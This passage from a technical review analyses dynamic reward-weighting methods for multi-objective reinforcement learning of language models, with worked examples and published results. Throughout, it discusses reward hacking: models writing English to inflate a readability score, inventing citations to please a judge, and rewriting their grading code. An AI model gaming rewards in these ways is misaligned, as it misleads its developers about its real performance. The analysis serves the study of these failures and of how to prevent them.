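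In their experiments, DVAO did better than training on the plain weighted sum.

| Model and task | Accuracy: weighted sum → DVAO | Length or format compliance: weighted sum → DVAO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B, maths | 38.99 → 42.19 | 96.39 → 99.91 |
| Qwen3, 8B, maths | 46.26 → 47.49 | 98.71 → 99.92 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B, tool use | 51.02 → 56.66 | 60.48 → 76.65 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B, tool use | 58.38 → 63.00 | 76.42 → 79.21 |

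Jiang and colleagues credit these gains to adaptive weighting between terms, but algebraically, no such adaptation can occur within any group. The gains could instead come from smaller updates on conflicting prompts or from differences between training runs. DVAO also beat GDPO, by a very wide margin on maths. Jiang and colleagues call the scheme hyperparameter-free, but the developer's nominal weights still set the balance between terms, and the paper's experiments vary the accuracy weight from 0.1 to 0.9. They report accuracy and compliance but did not test for reward hacking.

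### SAW: dividing the spread by the average score

SAW (Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting) aims to take weight away from saturated terms. He and colleagues measure each term's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean, across the whole training batch. Each term's weight is its share of the total:

ωₖ = (σₖ/μₖ) / Σₗ (σₗ/μₗ)

For a pass/fail term with pass rate p, the coefficient of variation is √((1 − p)/p), which falls as the pass rate rises. If answers satisfy one term 5% of the time and another 90% of the time, their coefficients are 4.36 and 0.33, so the harder term gets 93% of the weight and the easier one 7%.

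SAW's effective weights depend on whether a developer uses it with GRPO or GDPO. With GRPO, SAW multiplies the raw rewards by its weights before the usual normalisation, so the effective weights are proportional to σ/μ. Each term's influence is its effective weight times σ, which is proportional to σ²/μ. For a pass/fail term, σ²/μ equals the failure rate, 1 − p. The two terms above would therefore have influences in the ratio 0.95 to 0.10.

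With GDPO, SAW multiplies scores that GDPO has already divided by their spread. The spread roughly cancels:

(σₖ/μₖ) × (1/σₖ) ≈ 1/μₖ

The raw term with the lowest average therefore gains most. For the same two terms, the ratio of effective weights is 20 to 1.11, or 18 to 1. The cancellation is only approximate because SAW measures spread across the batch, which includes differences between easy and hard prompts, while GDPO measures it within each group.

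The four-answer group shows how much these choices matter. Treating the group as a whole batch gives the following figures, before GDPO's batch-wide division:

| Rule | Effective weight: correctness | Effective weight: clarity | Advantage of A (right, less clear) | Advantage of C (wrong, clearer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.99 | 1.99 | +0.90 | −0.90 |
| MO-GRPO, GDPO | 2.00 | 20.00 | 0 | 0 |
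| DVAO | 1.82 | 1.82 | +0.82 | −0.82 |
| SAW with GRPO | 2.00 | 0.12 | +0.99 | −0.99 |
| SAW with GDPO | 3.78 | 2.22 | +1.78 | −1.78 |

Here SAW repairs the tie that GDPO created, because clarity scores are high as well as nearly uniform.

SAW's weights can change abruptly when very few answers satisfy a term. A term that one answer in 500 satisfies has a coefficient of variation of about 22, so if it were paired with a term that half the answers satisfy, it would get 96% of the weight. If that one answer also failed, the term would have no spread and its weight would drop to zero. SAW recalculates its weights from scratch at every step, so nothing smooths out these jumps.

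The weights also depend on where a scale's zero lies. Suppose a judge's scores average 8 with a standard deviation of 1. The coefficient of variation is 0.125 if scores are measured from zero, but 0.5 if they are measured from the lowest score in the batch, say 6. He and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and subtract the theoretical minimum from rewards that can be zero or negative. For learned reward models without known limits, they suggest subtracting the lowest score in the batch instead.

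The main test of SAW used the same tool-use task as Liu and colleagues. Under equally weighted GRPO, the format reward stayed near zero until correctness had largely levelled off, after about 25 to 30 steps. That order fits the correctness reward's wider range. SAW then moved weight to format, which rose earlier than under the other methods.

The gains in final accuracy were modest.

| Method | Tool use, 1.5B | Tool use, 3B | Summaries, 1.5B (out of 20) |
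|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.55% | 36.27% | 18.20 |
| GRPO with gradient rule | 33.41% | 35.60% | 18.76 |
| GRPO with SAW | 33.53% | 36.35% | 18.80 |
| GDPO | 33.82% | 35.58% | 18.80 |
| GDPO with gradient rule | 33.93% | 36.43% | 18.94 |
| GDPO with SAW | 34.02% | 36.62% | 19.07 |

SAW came first in each set of three, but some margins were under 0.1 percentage points. He et al. averaged four evaluation runs, which reduces evaluation noise but does not show how much the results would vary across repeated training runs. SAW has a clearer advantage in speed. It added less than 3% to the time per training step, compared with 159% to 189% for the gradient rule.

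He and colleagues did not test for reward hacking, and their summary experiment could not have detected a policy exploiting its judge. The same Gemini model scored quality and conciseness, using the same procedure, in both training and evaluation. If the policy had learned to get higher scores from that judge without writing better summaries, the reported score would still have risen.

### The gradient rule: favouring the largest immediate gain

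The gradient rule in that comparison comes from Lu and colleagues. It chooses weights so that the next update raises the plain, unweighted sum of all the rewards as much as possible, with a penalty for changing the weights too quickly. For each term, it multiplies the previous weight by an exponential factor:

new wᵢ ∝ old wᵢ × exp(s·Iᵢ), where Iᵢ = gᵢ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

Here gᵢ is term i's gradient, and s is the step size, a learning rate η divided by a regularisation factor μ. This μ is unrelated to the mean above. The rule then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Iᵢ is the squared length of term i's gradient plus a measure of how well that gradient aligns with the others. A term gains weight if its gradient is long and points in the same direction as the rest.

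If two perpendicular gradients have norms of 3 and 1, with equal starting weights and s = 0.1, the values of I are 9 and 1. The factors are then e^0.9 = 2.46 and e^0.1 = 1.11, which give weights of 0.69 and 0.31 after one step. For the same pair, the multi-task method MGDA gives 0.1 and 0.9. The rules move the weights in opposite directions because MGDA favours the task that is improving slowly, while the gradient rule favours the term that currently adds most to the total.

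The effect compounds with each step, so if the gradients stayed the same, the term with the longer gradient would have 98% of the weight after five steps. Lu and colleagues prove that the ratio between any two weights stays bounded if the step sizes shrink fast enough for their sum to converge, but the bound is very loose. It is e³⁶ for two terms with equal starting weights, gradients no longer than 3 and step sizes that sum to 1. In practice, a small step size keeps the weights moderate.

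Alignment between gradients affects the weights only when there are three or more reward terms. With two, the change in the ratio of the weights depends on I₁ − I₂, which simplifies to ‖g₁‖² − ‖g₂‖², so the term with the longer gradient gains relative weight even if the two gradients conflict. He and colleagues used two rewards in all their experiments, so their comparison tested a rule that favoured whichever reward had the longer gradient.

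Lu and colleagues interpret a long gradient as a sign that the model has not yet learned a term well. Wu and colleagues' experiments with separate tasks give a reason to doubt this, because tasks with longer gradients often improved less. In Lu and colleagues' maths runs, though, the weights moved in a sensible direction. Accuracy, conciseness and clarity each started with a weight of about a third. The model learned conciseness quickly, and the weight on it fell to about 0.2. Most of the difference went to accuracy, whose weight kept rising. Accuracy and clarity seemed to push the model in similar directions, which would have raised both weights.

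The table compares the gradient rule with the best of three fixed weightings on each measure, for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. REINFORCE and RLOO are reinforcement learning algorithms that, like GRPO, learn from the scores of sampled answers. Each figure is an average over the checkpoints with the best trade-offs in a run.

| Algorithm | Accuracy: best fixed → gradient rule | Tokens: best fixed → gradient rule | Clarity: best fixed → gradient rule |
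|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.836 → 0.836 | 831 → 650 | 0.960 → 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | 0.764 → 0.802 | 1,336 → 1,202 | 0.850 → 0.868 |
| RLOO | 0.830 → 0.820 | 824 → 701 | 0.940 → 0.980 |

The rule also reached its best trade-offs about six training steps sooner on average, out of roughly 70. The benefit was limited on the other models, Ministral 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, where shorter answers consistently meant lower accuracy. Lu and colleagues think reweighting cannot remove this conflict between brevity and accuracy.

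These runs lacked two common restraints on how far a policy moves from its original behaviour in pursuit of reward. Lu and colleagues left out the KL penalty, which discourages drift from a reference model, because their derivation assumes that the overall gradient is a weighted sum of the terms' gradients. Clipping breaks the same assumption, so they raised its limit from a standard 0.2 to 100, which in effect disabled it. They also tried standard clipping and got worse results. Their evaluation covers the three rewarded qualities and includes no separate test for hacking, so it cannot show whether removing the restraints did any harm.

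### The hypervolume rule: scaling the whole reward

Lu and colleagues propose another rule for developers who already have nominal weights in mind. It keeps the terms' relative weights fixed and multiplies the whole reward by a number that depends on whether the latest checkpoint offers a new trade-off.

The measure is hypervolume. With two objectives, each checkpoint is a point on a graph, and it covers the rectangle between that point and a reference point such as zero. The hypervolume is the area that all the rectangles cover together. Suppose the best checkpoint so far scores 0.8 on accuracy and 0.5 on conciseness, covering an area of 0.40. A new checkpoint scoring 0.7 on both covers 0.49, of which 0.35 overlaps with the first. It therefore adds 0.14. The multiplier is

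m = 0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(added hypervolume)

which comes to 0.71 in this case. A checkpoint that adds nothing gives 0.5, and the multiplier can never exceed 2.

The rule multiplies every term's weight by the same factor, m, so the terms' relative weights don't change. The policy learns faster after a checkpoint that expands the range of trade-offs and more slowly after one that does not. The scores come from a validation set, which protects against memorising the training problems, but they use the same reward terms as training, so a checkpoint that exploits a flawed term could earn a larger multiplier.

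Under the standard GRPO formula, the rule does not even change the speed. Every answer in a group has the same multiplier, which scales the reward differences and their standard deviation equally, so it cancels when GRPO divides one by the other. The rule can affect GRPO only if the implementation skips that division or adds something to the reward after scaling, such as a KL penalty. In basic REINFORCE, the multiplier does not cancel.

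With REINFORCE and weights that emphasised accuracy, the rule raised accuracy from 0.789 to 0.805 and slightly improved length and clarity. With equal weights, it shortened answers but lowered accuracy and clarity. Equal weights produced the largest multipliers, and Lu and colleagues suggest that overly aggressive updates can hinder training. On average, the rule did not reach its best trade-offs noticeably sooner than fixed weights did.

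### DRBO: favouring the weakest or the fastest-rising term

In *DRBO* (Dynamic Reward Balancing Optimization), Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) make the most direct attempt to help neglected terms. They argue that a model's weakest metric limits its overall usefulness. Their method standardises each reward using the mean and standard deviation of 200 sampled scores, then recalculates the weights every few steps using one of two formulas.

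The "inverse" version sets each weight in proportion to

Wⱼ / (average standardised score + 1 + bonus)

where Wⱼ is the developer's target weight. A lower average gives a higher weight. If two terms average +0.5 and −0.5, and we ignore the bonus, the denominators are 1.5 and 0.5, so the weaker term gets 75% of the weight. The multiplier on the raw score is this weight divided by the standard deviation of the 200 samples, so a narrow scale also raises it.

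The "weakest" term, which the rule favours, is the one that has risen least above its own sample average or fallen furthest below it, because standardising measures each term against that average. It may not be the term with the lowest raw score. On the shopping benchmark, for example, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had its lowest raw score in text extraction, and that score was lower under the inverse rule (3.45) than under equal weights (3.62).

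The "delta" version gives more weight to terms whose running averages are rising faster, which Chen and colleagues describe as terms with more potential to improve. It lowers the weight of a term that is stuck at a low score, whereas the inverse version raises it.

The bonus comes from research on choosing between options with uncertain payoffs, where it encourages a system to try neglected options. It is larger for metrics that the algorithm has sampled less often. The delta version uses it to raise the weights of those metrics, as intended, but the published formula for the inverse version puts it in the denominator, which lowers their weights.

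Chen and colleagues tested both versions on question answering with citations and on online shopping tasks. Each row shows the average across metrics.

| Model and task | Untrained | Equal weights | Inverse | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, ASQA questions | 44.46 | 46.11 | 47.11 | 47.56 |
| Llama 3 8B, ASQA questions | 43.62 | 48.71 | 49.15 | 47.68 |
| Llama 2 7B, ELI5 questions | 28.07 | 32.58 | 31.65 | 32.62 |
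| Llama 3 8B, ELI5 questions | 35.32 | 36.46 | 36.92 | 36.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, shopping | 36.92 | 34.67 | 36.31 | 34.00 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, shopping | 37.19 | 38.93 | 39.52 | 38.20 |
| Llama 3 8B, shopping | 48.27 | 45.88 | 51.58 | 48.29 |

The inverse version beat equal weights in six of seven comparisons, and the delta version did so in four. Their largest gain over equal weights was on Llama 3 8B's shopping tasks, where the inverse version raised the named-entity recognition score from 44.15 to 67.59, while the multilingual score fell from 53.12 to 38.85. On the smallest Llama model, neither version matched the untrained model. Doubling the target weight on named entities raised the inverse version's average on that model from 36.31 to 39.27, a bigger gain than switching from equal weights to the inverse rule.

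Chen and colleagues examine only a few example outputs to see whether their method causes reward hacking. One task was to identify the intended audience in the search query "van heusen formal shirts for men". The untrained and equally weighted models answered "1", while both DRBO versions correctly identified men. This shows an improvement on one query but is little evidence of how often hacking occurs.

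Another example from the paper shows why reading outputs is useful. The task was to translate a listing title for Loop Quiet earplugs into Spanish. The inverse version's translation scored 19 on BLEU-4, a metric that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, compared with 15 for equal weights and 1 for the untrained model. But the highest-scoring translation begins with "Limpieza de rueda", which means "wheel cleaning", and ends with a passage in English about how clear and accurate the translation is. A flawed translation can therefore score higher on BLEU-4 than the alternatives, though the example does not show that DRBO caused these faults.

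*Focal Reward* (2026) applies a similar idea to rubrics, in which a judge scores an answer against a list of criteria. It estimates how close each criterion is to its maximum score and shifts weight from those near the maximum to those with the most room to improve. Its stated aim is to prevent answers from earning a high total reward despite flawed behaviour. The method doesn't change the judge or the rubric, so it can correct the balance between criteria but not errors in how the judge scores a criterion.

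### The rules compared

In this table, "favours" refers to the effective weight on a raw reward term. For plain GRPO and DVAO, where all terms keep their nominal ratio, it refers instead to how much influence each term has.

| Rule | Signal it uses | Term it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO, for comparison | Spread of the total reward in the group | Terms with a large spread have more influence |
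| MO-GRPO and GDPO | Each term's spread in the group | Terms with a small spread |
| DVAO | Each term's spread in the group, which cancels out | Same balance as plain GRPO, with smaller updates where terms conflict |
| SAW with GRPO | Spread divided by mean, across the batch | Terms with a large spread relative to their average |
| SAW with GDPO | Spread divided by mean, across the batch | Terms with a low average score |
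| Gradient rule | Length and alignment of each term's gradient | Terms with long gradients that align with the others |
| Hypervolume rule | New trade-offs on a validation set | None, since it scales the whole reward |
| DRBO, inverse | Average standardised score | The term furthest below, or least above, its own sample average |
| DRBO, delta | Change in average standardised score | The fastest-rising term |
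| Focal Reward | Estimated saturation of each criterion | Criteria with the most room to improve |

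## The case that balancing the terms prevents reward hacking

In a plain sum of rewards, the terms whose scores vary most have the most influence on the update, so the model can learn to raise them and neglect the rest. On this view, that imbalance is a cause of reward hacking, and evening out the terms' influence removes it.

The idea is older than the GRPO variants. *Optimizing Language Models with Fair and Stable Reward Composition in Reinforcement Learning* (EMNLP 2024) treated the total reward as a weighted sum and, drawing on fairness theory, updated the weights during training to reduce the disparity between rewards.

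### Two theorems about influence

Ichihara and colleagues make the argument precise with two theorems about the correlation between a reward term and the advantage. When the correlation is near 1, the update favours almost exactly the answers that score well on that term. When it is near 0, the term hardly affects the update, and when it is negative, the update tends to discourage answers that score well on the term.

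For GRPO, the correlation is

corr(rₖ, A) = (σₖ² + Xₖ) / (σ·σₖ)

where σₖ is the term's standard deviation, σ is that of the total reward, and Xₖ is the sum of the term's covariances with the other terms. The advantage's covariance with a term is the term's own variance plus Xₖ, all divided by σ. Dividing by σₖ turns this into a correlation.

If the terms are uncorrelated, Xₖ is zero and the formula reduces to σₖ/σ, which gave the earlier correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 for standard deviations of 1 and 5. The imbalance is worse if the terms conflict. If the correlation between the same two terms is −0.5, the larger term's correlation with the advantage stays at 0.98, but the smaller one's falls to −0.33. The update then tends to favour answers that do badly on the smaller term, even though the developer gave it a positive weight.

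Skipping GRPO's division by the standard deviation leaves this imbalance unchanged. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example with three rewards in which one reward's variance is about 91% of the total's variance. To correct this, it calculates the denominator from correlations, which don't depend on scale, but it keeps the ordinary total in the numerator, so the large term still dominates the ranking of answers.

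MO-GRPO's per-term normalisation does change the numerator. The second theorem gives the resulting correlation for K terms:

corr(rₖ, A) = (1 + Zₖ) / √(K + Y)

Here Zₖ is the sum of term k's correlations with the other terms, and Y is the sum of Zₖ over all the terms. If the terms are uncorrelated, Zₖ and Y are zero, which leaves the 1/√K given earlier. Two terms have equal influence even if they are correlated. In the conflicting example, both terms have a correlation of 0.5 with the advantage, instead of −0.33 and 0.98.

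The proofs assume very large groups, but the translation experiments used at most eight answers per prompt. The proofs also describe how an update scores the current answers, which does not show where many updates will lead.

### MO-GRPO's experiments

Ichihara and colleagues tested MO-GRPO on four kinds of problem. The simplest was a bandit problem, in which a policy chooses among 50 options and receives a score on each reward, and another was a simulated control task. They report that MO-GRPO spread influence more evenly across the rewards than GRPO did and learned more stably.

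The most striking results come from translation. They trained three models with about 3 billion parameters each to translate English into Japanese, using two rewards. BLEURT is a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference, and jReadability measures how easy a Japanese text is to read. A GPT-4o-mini judge served as the outside evaluator. An untrained model's win rate is 50% by definition. These are the results for Llama 3.2:

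| Method | Readability | BLEURT | Judged win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.90 | 0.60 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.66 | 68.8% |

The model trained with GRPO raised its readability score by writing English instead of Japanese, but its BLEURT score was lower and the judge preferred the untrained model. Ichihara and colleagues did not see this behaviour with MO-GRPO.

The difference in spread is a plausible cause. On the test texts, the standard deviation of readability was 2 to 3.5 times that of BLEURT, depending on the model and type of text. However, these figures describe variation between texts, while the theorems concern variation between answers to the same prompt.

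Results for the other models were more mixed. Sarashina, a model specialised for Japanese, scored 0.66 on BLEURT and 0.70 on readability before training. With two answers per prompt, GRPO improved both, to 0.67 and 0.77. With six, readability rose to 0.87 but BLEURT fell to 0.64. MO-GRPO kept BLEURT at 0.68 or 0.69 and readability at about 0.75 for every group size, and training on BLEURT alone raised the BLEURT score to only 0.70. GRPO had clearly overdone readability, yet the judge still preferred its Sarashina translations to the untrained model's. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO raised readability without lowering BLEURT. An imbalance in scale therefore creates a risk of hacking, but the amount of harm depends on the model.

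In the instruction-following test, one reward came from a reward model that tends to prefer long answers, and the other rewarded staying close to the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised the Llama model's score on the first from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when two important rewards conflict. The second theorem helps explain the result, because the more strongly two terms conflict, the closer both correlations get to zero. But they report no judged win rate for this task, so it is unclear whether GRPO's answers were worse or whether MO-GRPO had prevented the model from learning.

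The MO-GRPO paper also tests replacing the method's changing normalisation with fixed means and standard deviations, estimated in advance from older translation data. MO-GRPO did slightly better, but neither method showed reward hacking. The paper concludes that putting the rewards on a reasonable scale matters more than normalising them within each group. This supports balancing the terms but weakens the case for doing it dynamically. A developer who measures each term's spread before training may get most of the benefit, although the fixed figures can become unsuitable if the mix of texts changes.

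### Balancing a flawed measure against a sound one

The Japanese results seem to show that balancing can stop a model from exploiting a plainly flawed readability measure. A similar experiment with Chinese shows why it worked. The rewards were BLEURT and TRank. TRank measures readability in many languages, and it also gave good scores to text that wasn't Chinese. Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama with the original TRank reward and with a version that heavily penalized non-Chinese text.

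| Method | Non-Chinese output, original reward | Non-Chinese output, with penalty | Judged win rate, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.7% | 14.7% | 50% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

With the original reward, MO-GRPO reduced the hack because BLEURT gives low scores to translations in the wrong language, and balancing gave BLEURT enough influence to affect training. Fixing the flawed reward with a penalty worked better. Plain GRPO with the penalty produced less non-Chinese text than MO-GRPO without it, and when both used the penalty, MO-GRPO's remaining advantage in win rate was 2.5 percentage points.

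Balancing can limit exploitation when another term in the sum penalises the exploit. If no term penalises it, no set of positive weights will discourage it. For example, a model that learns to raise its score from a judge by using confident phrasing loses no reward on a format check or a length limit.

Several terms can also share a flaw. Suppose two judge models both overrate confident phrasing, so their scores have a correlation of 0.8, and a third term measures factual accuracy and is uncorrelated with either. By the second theorem, each judge's score then has a correlation of 0.84 with the MO-GRPO advantage, while factual accuracy has a correlation of only 0.47. All three terms have the same normalised weight, but the judges' shared bias counts twice.

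### RLMR: a penalty that changes with the group

Creative writing offers another case of a sound term restraining a flawed one. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, combined a reward model's score for writing quality with a pass/fail check of the prompt's constraints, such as a word limit. They object that with fixed weights, a well-written answer can get a positive advantage even when it breaks a constraint. Their method subtracts a penalty, δ, from every such answer, and recalculates it for each rollout group:

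δ = (n·v + n·γ − Σr) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of answers, k is how many break a constraint, v is the highest writing score among those k, Σr is the sum of all writing scores, and γ is a safety margin. This is the smallest penalty that puts every violating answer at least γ below the group's new mean.

In their example, three answers score 8, 8 and 3 for writing, and the second breaks a constraint. With γ = 1, its penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4. The adjusted scores are 8, 4 and 3, with a mean of 5, so only the first answer gets a positive advantage. The second answer still ranks above the third, which is badly written but follows the rules. The method guarantees that violations get a negative advantage, but it can still rank them above answers that follow the rules.

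On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Liao and colleagues report these scores for writing quality (WritingBench) and for following checkable instructions (IFEval):

| Training reward | WritingBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 6.14 | 83.36% |
| Writing quality only | 7.05 | 80.41% |
| Constraint check only | 5.73 | 82.77% |
| Fixed average of both | 7.13 | 84.04% |
| RLMR without filtering | 7.34 | 87.14% |
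| RLMR | 7.93 | 86.65% |

The filtering step discards groups in which all the answers score very high, all score very low or all break a constraint. It accounts for most of the improvement in writing over the fixed average, while the changing penalty seems to account for the better instruction-following. People who compared outputs on 200 prompts preferred RLMR to the fixed average in 33.5% of cases, with ties allowed.

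Training on writing quality alone shows how the reward model could be exploited. Reward rose higher than in any other run, but answers grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average and the model followed instructions less well. RLMR kept length under control, probably in part because long answers break word limits. RLMR puts the constraint check first, whereas MO-GRPO is designed to give the terms equal influence, so RLMR's success is better evidence for prioritizing a reliable term than for balancing the terms.

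### When balanced terms still lead to neglect

The argument for balancing is strongest for neglect, though balancing sometimes fails even there. Some of the best evidence for it comes from Liu and colleagues' GDPO, which normalises each term much as MO-GRPO does. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with rewards for correctness and length, the correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps under GRPO but kept rising under GDPO. In a programming task with two rewards, GDPO raised the share of tests passed on the Taco benchmark from 45.1% to 48.4% and produced fewer over-long answers.

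But GDPO did not prevent the early dip in correctness while the model maximised the length reward. Its advantage was that correctness recovered better afterwards. On the AIME problems, accuracy did not fully recover:

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

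Some loss of accuracy may be acceptable in exchange for shorter answers, since the untrained models exceeded the length limit on most AIME problems. But Liu and colleagues found a better trade-off for the 7-billion-parameter model by giving the length reward only to correct answers. With that change, GDPO reached 57.7% accuracy, above the untrained model, and the share of answers that were too long fell from 85.6% before training to 12.3%.

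Li and colleagues tested MO-GRPO directly and found much worse failures. They paired correctness with each of four easier rewards. In maths, one was for short answers and the other for negative answers. In programming, one was for finishing within 60 milliseconds of computing time and the other for finishing within 3 milliseconds, a limit no correct program could meet. The table gives pass@4 for correctness.

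| Easier reward and Qwen3 model | Trained on correctness alone | Plain average | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer, 1.7B | 0.481 | 0.138 | 0.151 |
| Short answer, 4B | 0.634 | 0.220 | 0.217 |
| Negative answer, 1.7B | 0.481 | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| Negative answer, 4B | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.021 |
| Under 60 ms, 1.7B | 0.325 | 0.096 | 0.148 |
| Under 60 ms, 4B | 0.593 | 0.350 | 0.372 |
| Under 3 ms, 1.7B | 0.325 | 0.000 | 0.016 |
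| Under 3 ms, 4B | 0.593 | 0.108 | 0.123 |

MO-GRPO did slightly better than the plain average in six of the eight comparisons, but it never came close to matching training on correctness alone. All these rewards are either 0 or 1, so none dominates because of its scale, but one causes trouble because it is much easier to earn.

A group of eight answers shows why equal influence isn't enough. Four are short guesses, all wrong. The other four are long attempts, of which two are right. With equal weights, the advantages are

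| Type of answer | Number | GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and wrong | 4 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Long and right | 2 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| Long and wrong | 2 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

MO-GRPO improves on GRPO by ranking right answers above short guesses. But the model cannot produce only the long attempts that succeed. Long attempts have an average advantage of −0.42, compared with +0.42 for guesses, so the update favours guessing. As the model guesses more often, it has fewer chances to learn how to solve the problem.

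Li and colleagues prove that GRPO ends up at the easier strategy in their two-strategy model when both rewards count equally. The proof doesn't extend to MO-GRPO, whose advantages depend on more than the total reward. In their numerical calculations, MO-GRPO also ended up at the easier strategy when few answers could earn both rewards. When enough answers could, the result depended on the model's behaviour at the start of training. This may help explain why MO-GRPO did well in translation, where a good Japanese sentence can score well on both rewards, and badly with negative answers, when only about 5% of problems had one.

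### Whether the terms deserve equal influence

MO-GRPO removes differences in scale, but some differences in influence may be worth keeping. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting can be a problem when objectives, such as safety and style, differ in importance or when some reward models are less reliable. They suggest adding weights that reflect priorities or confidence, but leave open how to choose them.

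Reliability does vary between terms. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues studied reward models that rate answers on several safety rules. Rules whose ratings were spread more evenly across the scale (higher entropy) tended to be worse at identifying the answers people preferred. Dividing each rule's ratings by their standard deviation would usually reduce the extra influence these rules get from their wide spread, so balancing could improve on a plain sum. But it would still give a poor rule as much influence as a good one.

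Normalisation can also cancel a weight that a developer deliberately set low, as it did with the weight on brevity for problems with no right answers. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports the same effect in language-model agents trained with GRPO and a small extra reward for prediction at each step. Varying that reward's coefficient over a tenfold range made no consistent difference to its influence, and training collapsed every time.

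## The case that reweighting pushes the policy towards the most exploitable term

When a rule raises the weight on a lagging reward term, the policy may get better at what the term is meant to measure, or it may exploit a flaw in the measure. Suppose a model that answers medical questions is trained with one reward term for correct answers and another in which a judge model scores how well the cited sources support them. The model soon learns to answer correctly, but its citation score lags because it cannot look anything up, so the rule raises the weight on citations. The model has almost no legitimate way to improve that score. However, the judge also gives credit for references that merely look real, so the easiest way to raise the score is to invent some, and the higher weight increases the reward for doing so.

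The weights matter most when an exploit raises one reward term but lowers another. Suppose invented references raise the citation score by 0.4 but leave less room for reasoning, which lowers the chance of a correct answer by 0.1. With weights of 0.1 on citations and 0.9 on correctness, inventing references gains 0.04 and loses 0.09, so training discourages it. If the rule changes the weights to 0.3 and 0.7, the same behaviour gains 0.12 and loses 0.07, so training encourages it. An exploit that lowers no other term increases the total reward at any positive weight, and reweighting can only change how quickly the policy learns it.

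The argument assumes that models exploit flaws more when legitimate reward is hard to get. Two studies offer some evidence for this, although neither changed any reward weights. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in text-based games, and most of them hacked more often as the tasks got harder. Those models had already finished training, but Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found a similar pattern during training on coding tasks where models could rewrite the code that graded them. The models solved tasks legitimately for a while, but returned to hacking with different strategies when legitimate reward stayed scarce.

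### Which rules the argument fits

The argument fits the inverse version of DRBO best, because that rule gives more weight to the term that has improved least. It also fits Focal Reward, which favours criteria with the most room to improve, and SAW, which favours terms that few answers satisfy. He and colleagues designed SAW because fixed weights dilute scarce, valuable signals from terms the model has not yet learned. The first answers to exploit a flaw would also produce a scarce signal, and SAW could not tell the difference, because its inputs are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, which do not show whether a high score came from a good answer or from exploiting the flaw.

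These rules also lower a term's weight again once its score rises. In the earlier example of DRBO's inverse version, the weaker term had 75% of the weight. If an exploit lifts that term's standardised average from −0.5 to +1.5, its share falls to 37.5%. The rule therefore gives the policy a stronger incentive to find a flaw than to keep exploiting it, but the policy still has no incentive to stop unless the exploit lowers its reward elsewhere.

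By contrast, DRBO's delta version gives little weight to a term whose score is stuck and raises the weight of a term whose score is rising quickly, which can happen when an exploit spreads quickly. The gradient rule could also raise the weight of an exploited term if the exploit produced a large gradient.

| Rule | While the term is stuck at a low score | As an exploit raises the score |
|---|---|---|
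| DRBO inverse, Focal Reward | More weight | Less weight |
| SAW, on a pass/fail term | More weight, if any answers pass | Less weight |
| DRBO delta | Less weight | More weight |
| Gradient rule | Depends on the gradient | Depends on the gradient |
| MO-GRPO and GDPO, on a pass/fail term | Large multiplier if only a few answers pass | Smaller multiplier until half of the answers pass |
| Plain GRPO, DVAO, hypervolume rule | Same balance between terms | Same balance between terms |

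MO-GRPO and GDPO don't track progress, so they don't respond to a lagging term as such. They can still magnify an exploit when it is rare.

### One exploit in a group of eight

Suppose a group has eight answers. Four earn only the main term, which is worth 1. One earns only the minor term, which is worth 0.1, by triggering a flaw. The other three earn nothing.

In the plain sum, the mean reward is 0.5125, and the exploiting answer is about 0.41 below it. Per-term normalisation removes the difference in scale, so the minor term has the same effect whether it was originally worth 0.1 or 100. The exploiting answer scores −1 on the main term and √7, or about 2.65, on the minor term, where it is the only success among the eight answers. With equal weights, its advantage is √7 − 1, or about 1.65, the highest in the group.

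| Type of answer | Number | Plain GRPO | Equal weights after normalising | Weight of 0.1 on the minor term after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the main term | 4 | +1.00 | +0.62 | +0.96 |
| Triggers the flaw | 1 | −0.84 | +1.65 | −0.74 |
| Earns nothing | 3 | −1.05 | −1.38 | −1.04 |

The effect is stronger in larger groups, because a single success in a group of G has a normalised score of √(G − 1). With 16 answers, half of them passing the main term, the exploiting answer's advantage would be +2.87. The effect weakens as the exploit spreads. If two of the eight answers used it, each would get +0.73. If three did, each would get +0.29, still slightly more than the +0.23 for answers that pass the main term.

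GDPO lets the developer apply a weight after normalising, and the last column shows that a weight of 0.1 makes the exploiting answer's advantage negative again. In this group, that advantage is positive only if the minor term's weight is above 0.38, and it is the highest only above 0.66. The example is therefore an argument against giving a minor term equal weight after normalising, not against per-term normalisation in general.

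When all eight answers fail the main term, plain GRPO no longer protects against exploitation of the minor term, because normalising cancels that term's small weight. The exploiting answer would get an advantage of +2.65, compared with +0.26 if the weight of 0.1 were applied after normalising (and before GDPO's batch-wide division).

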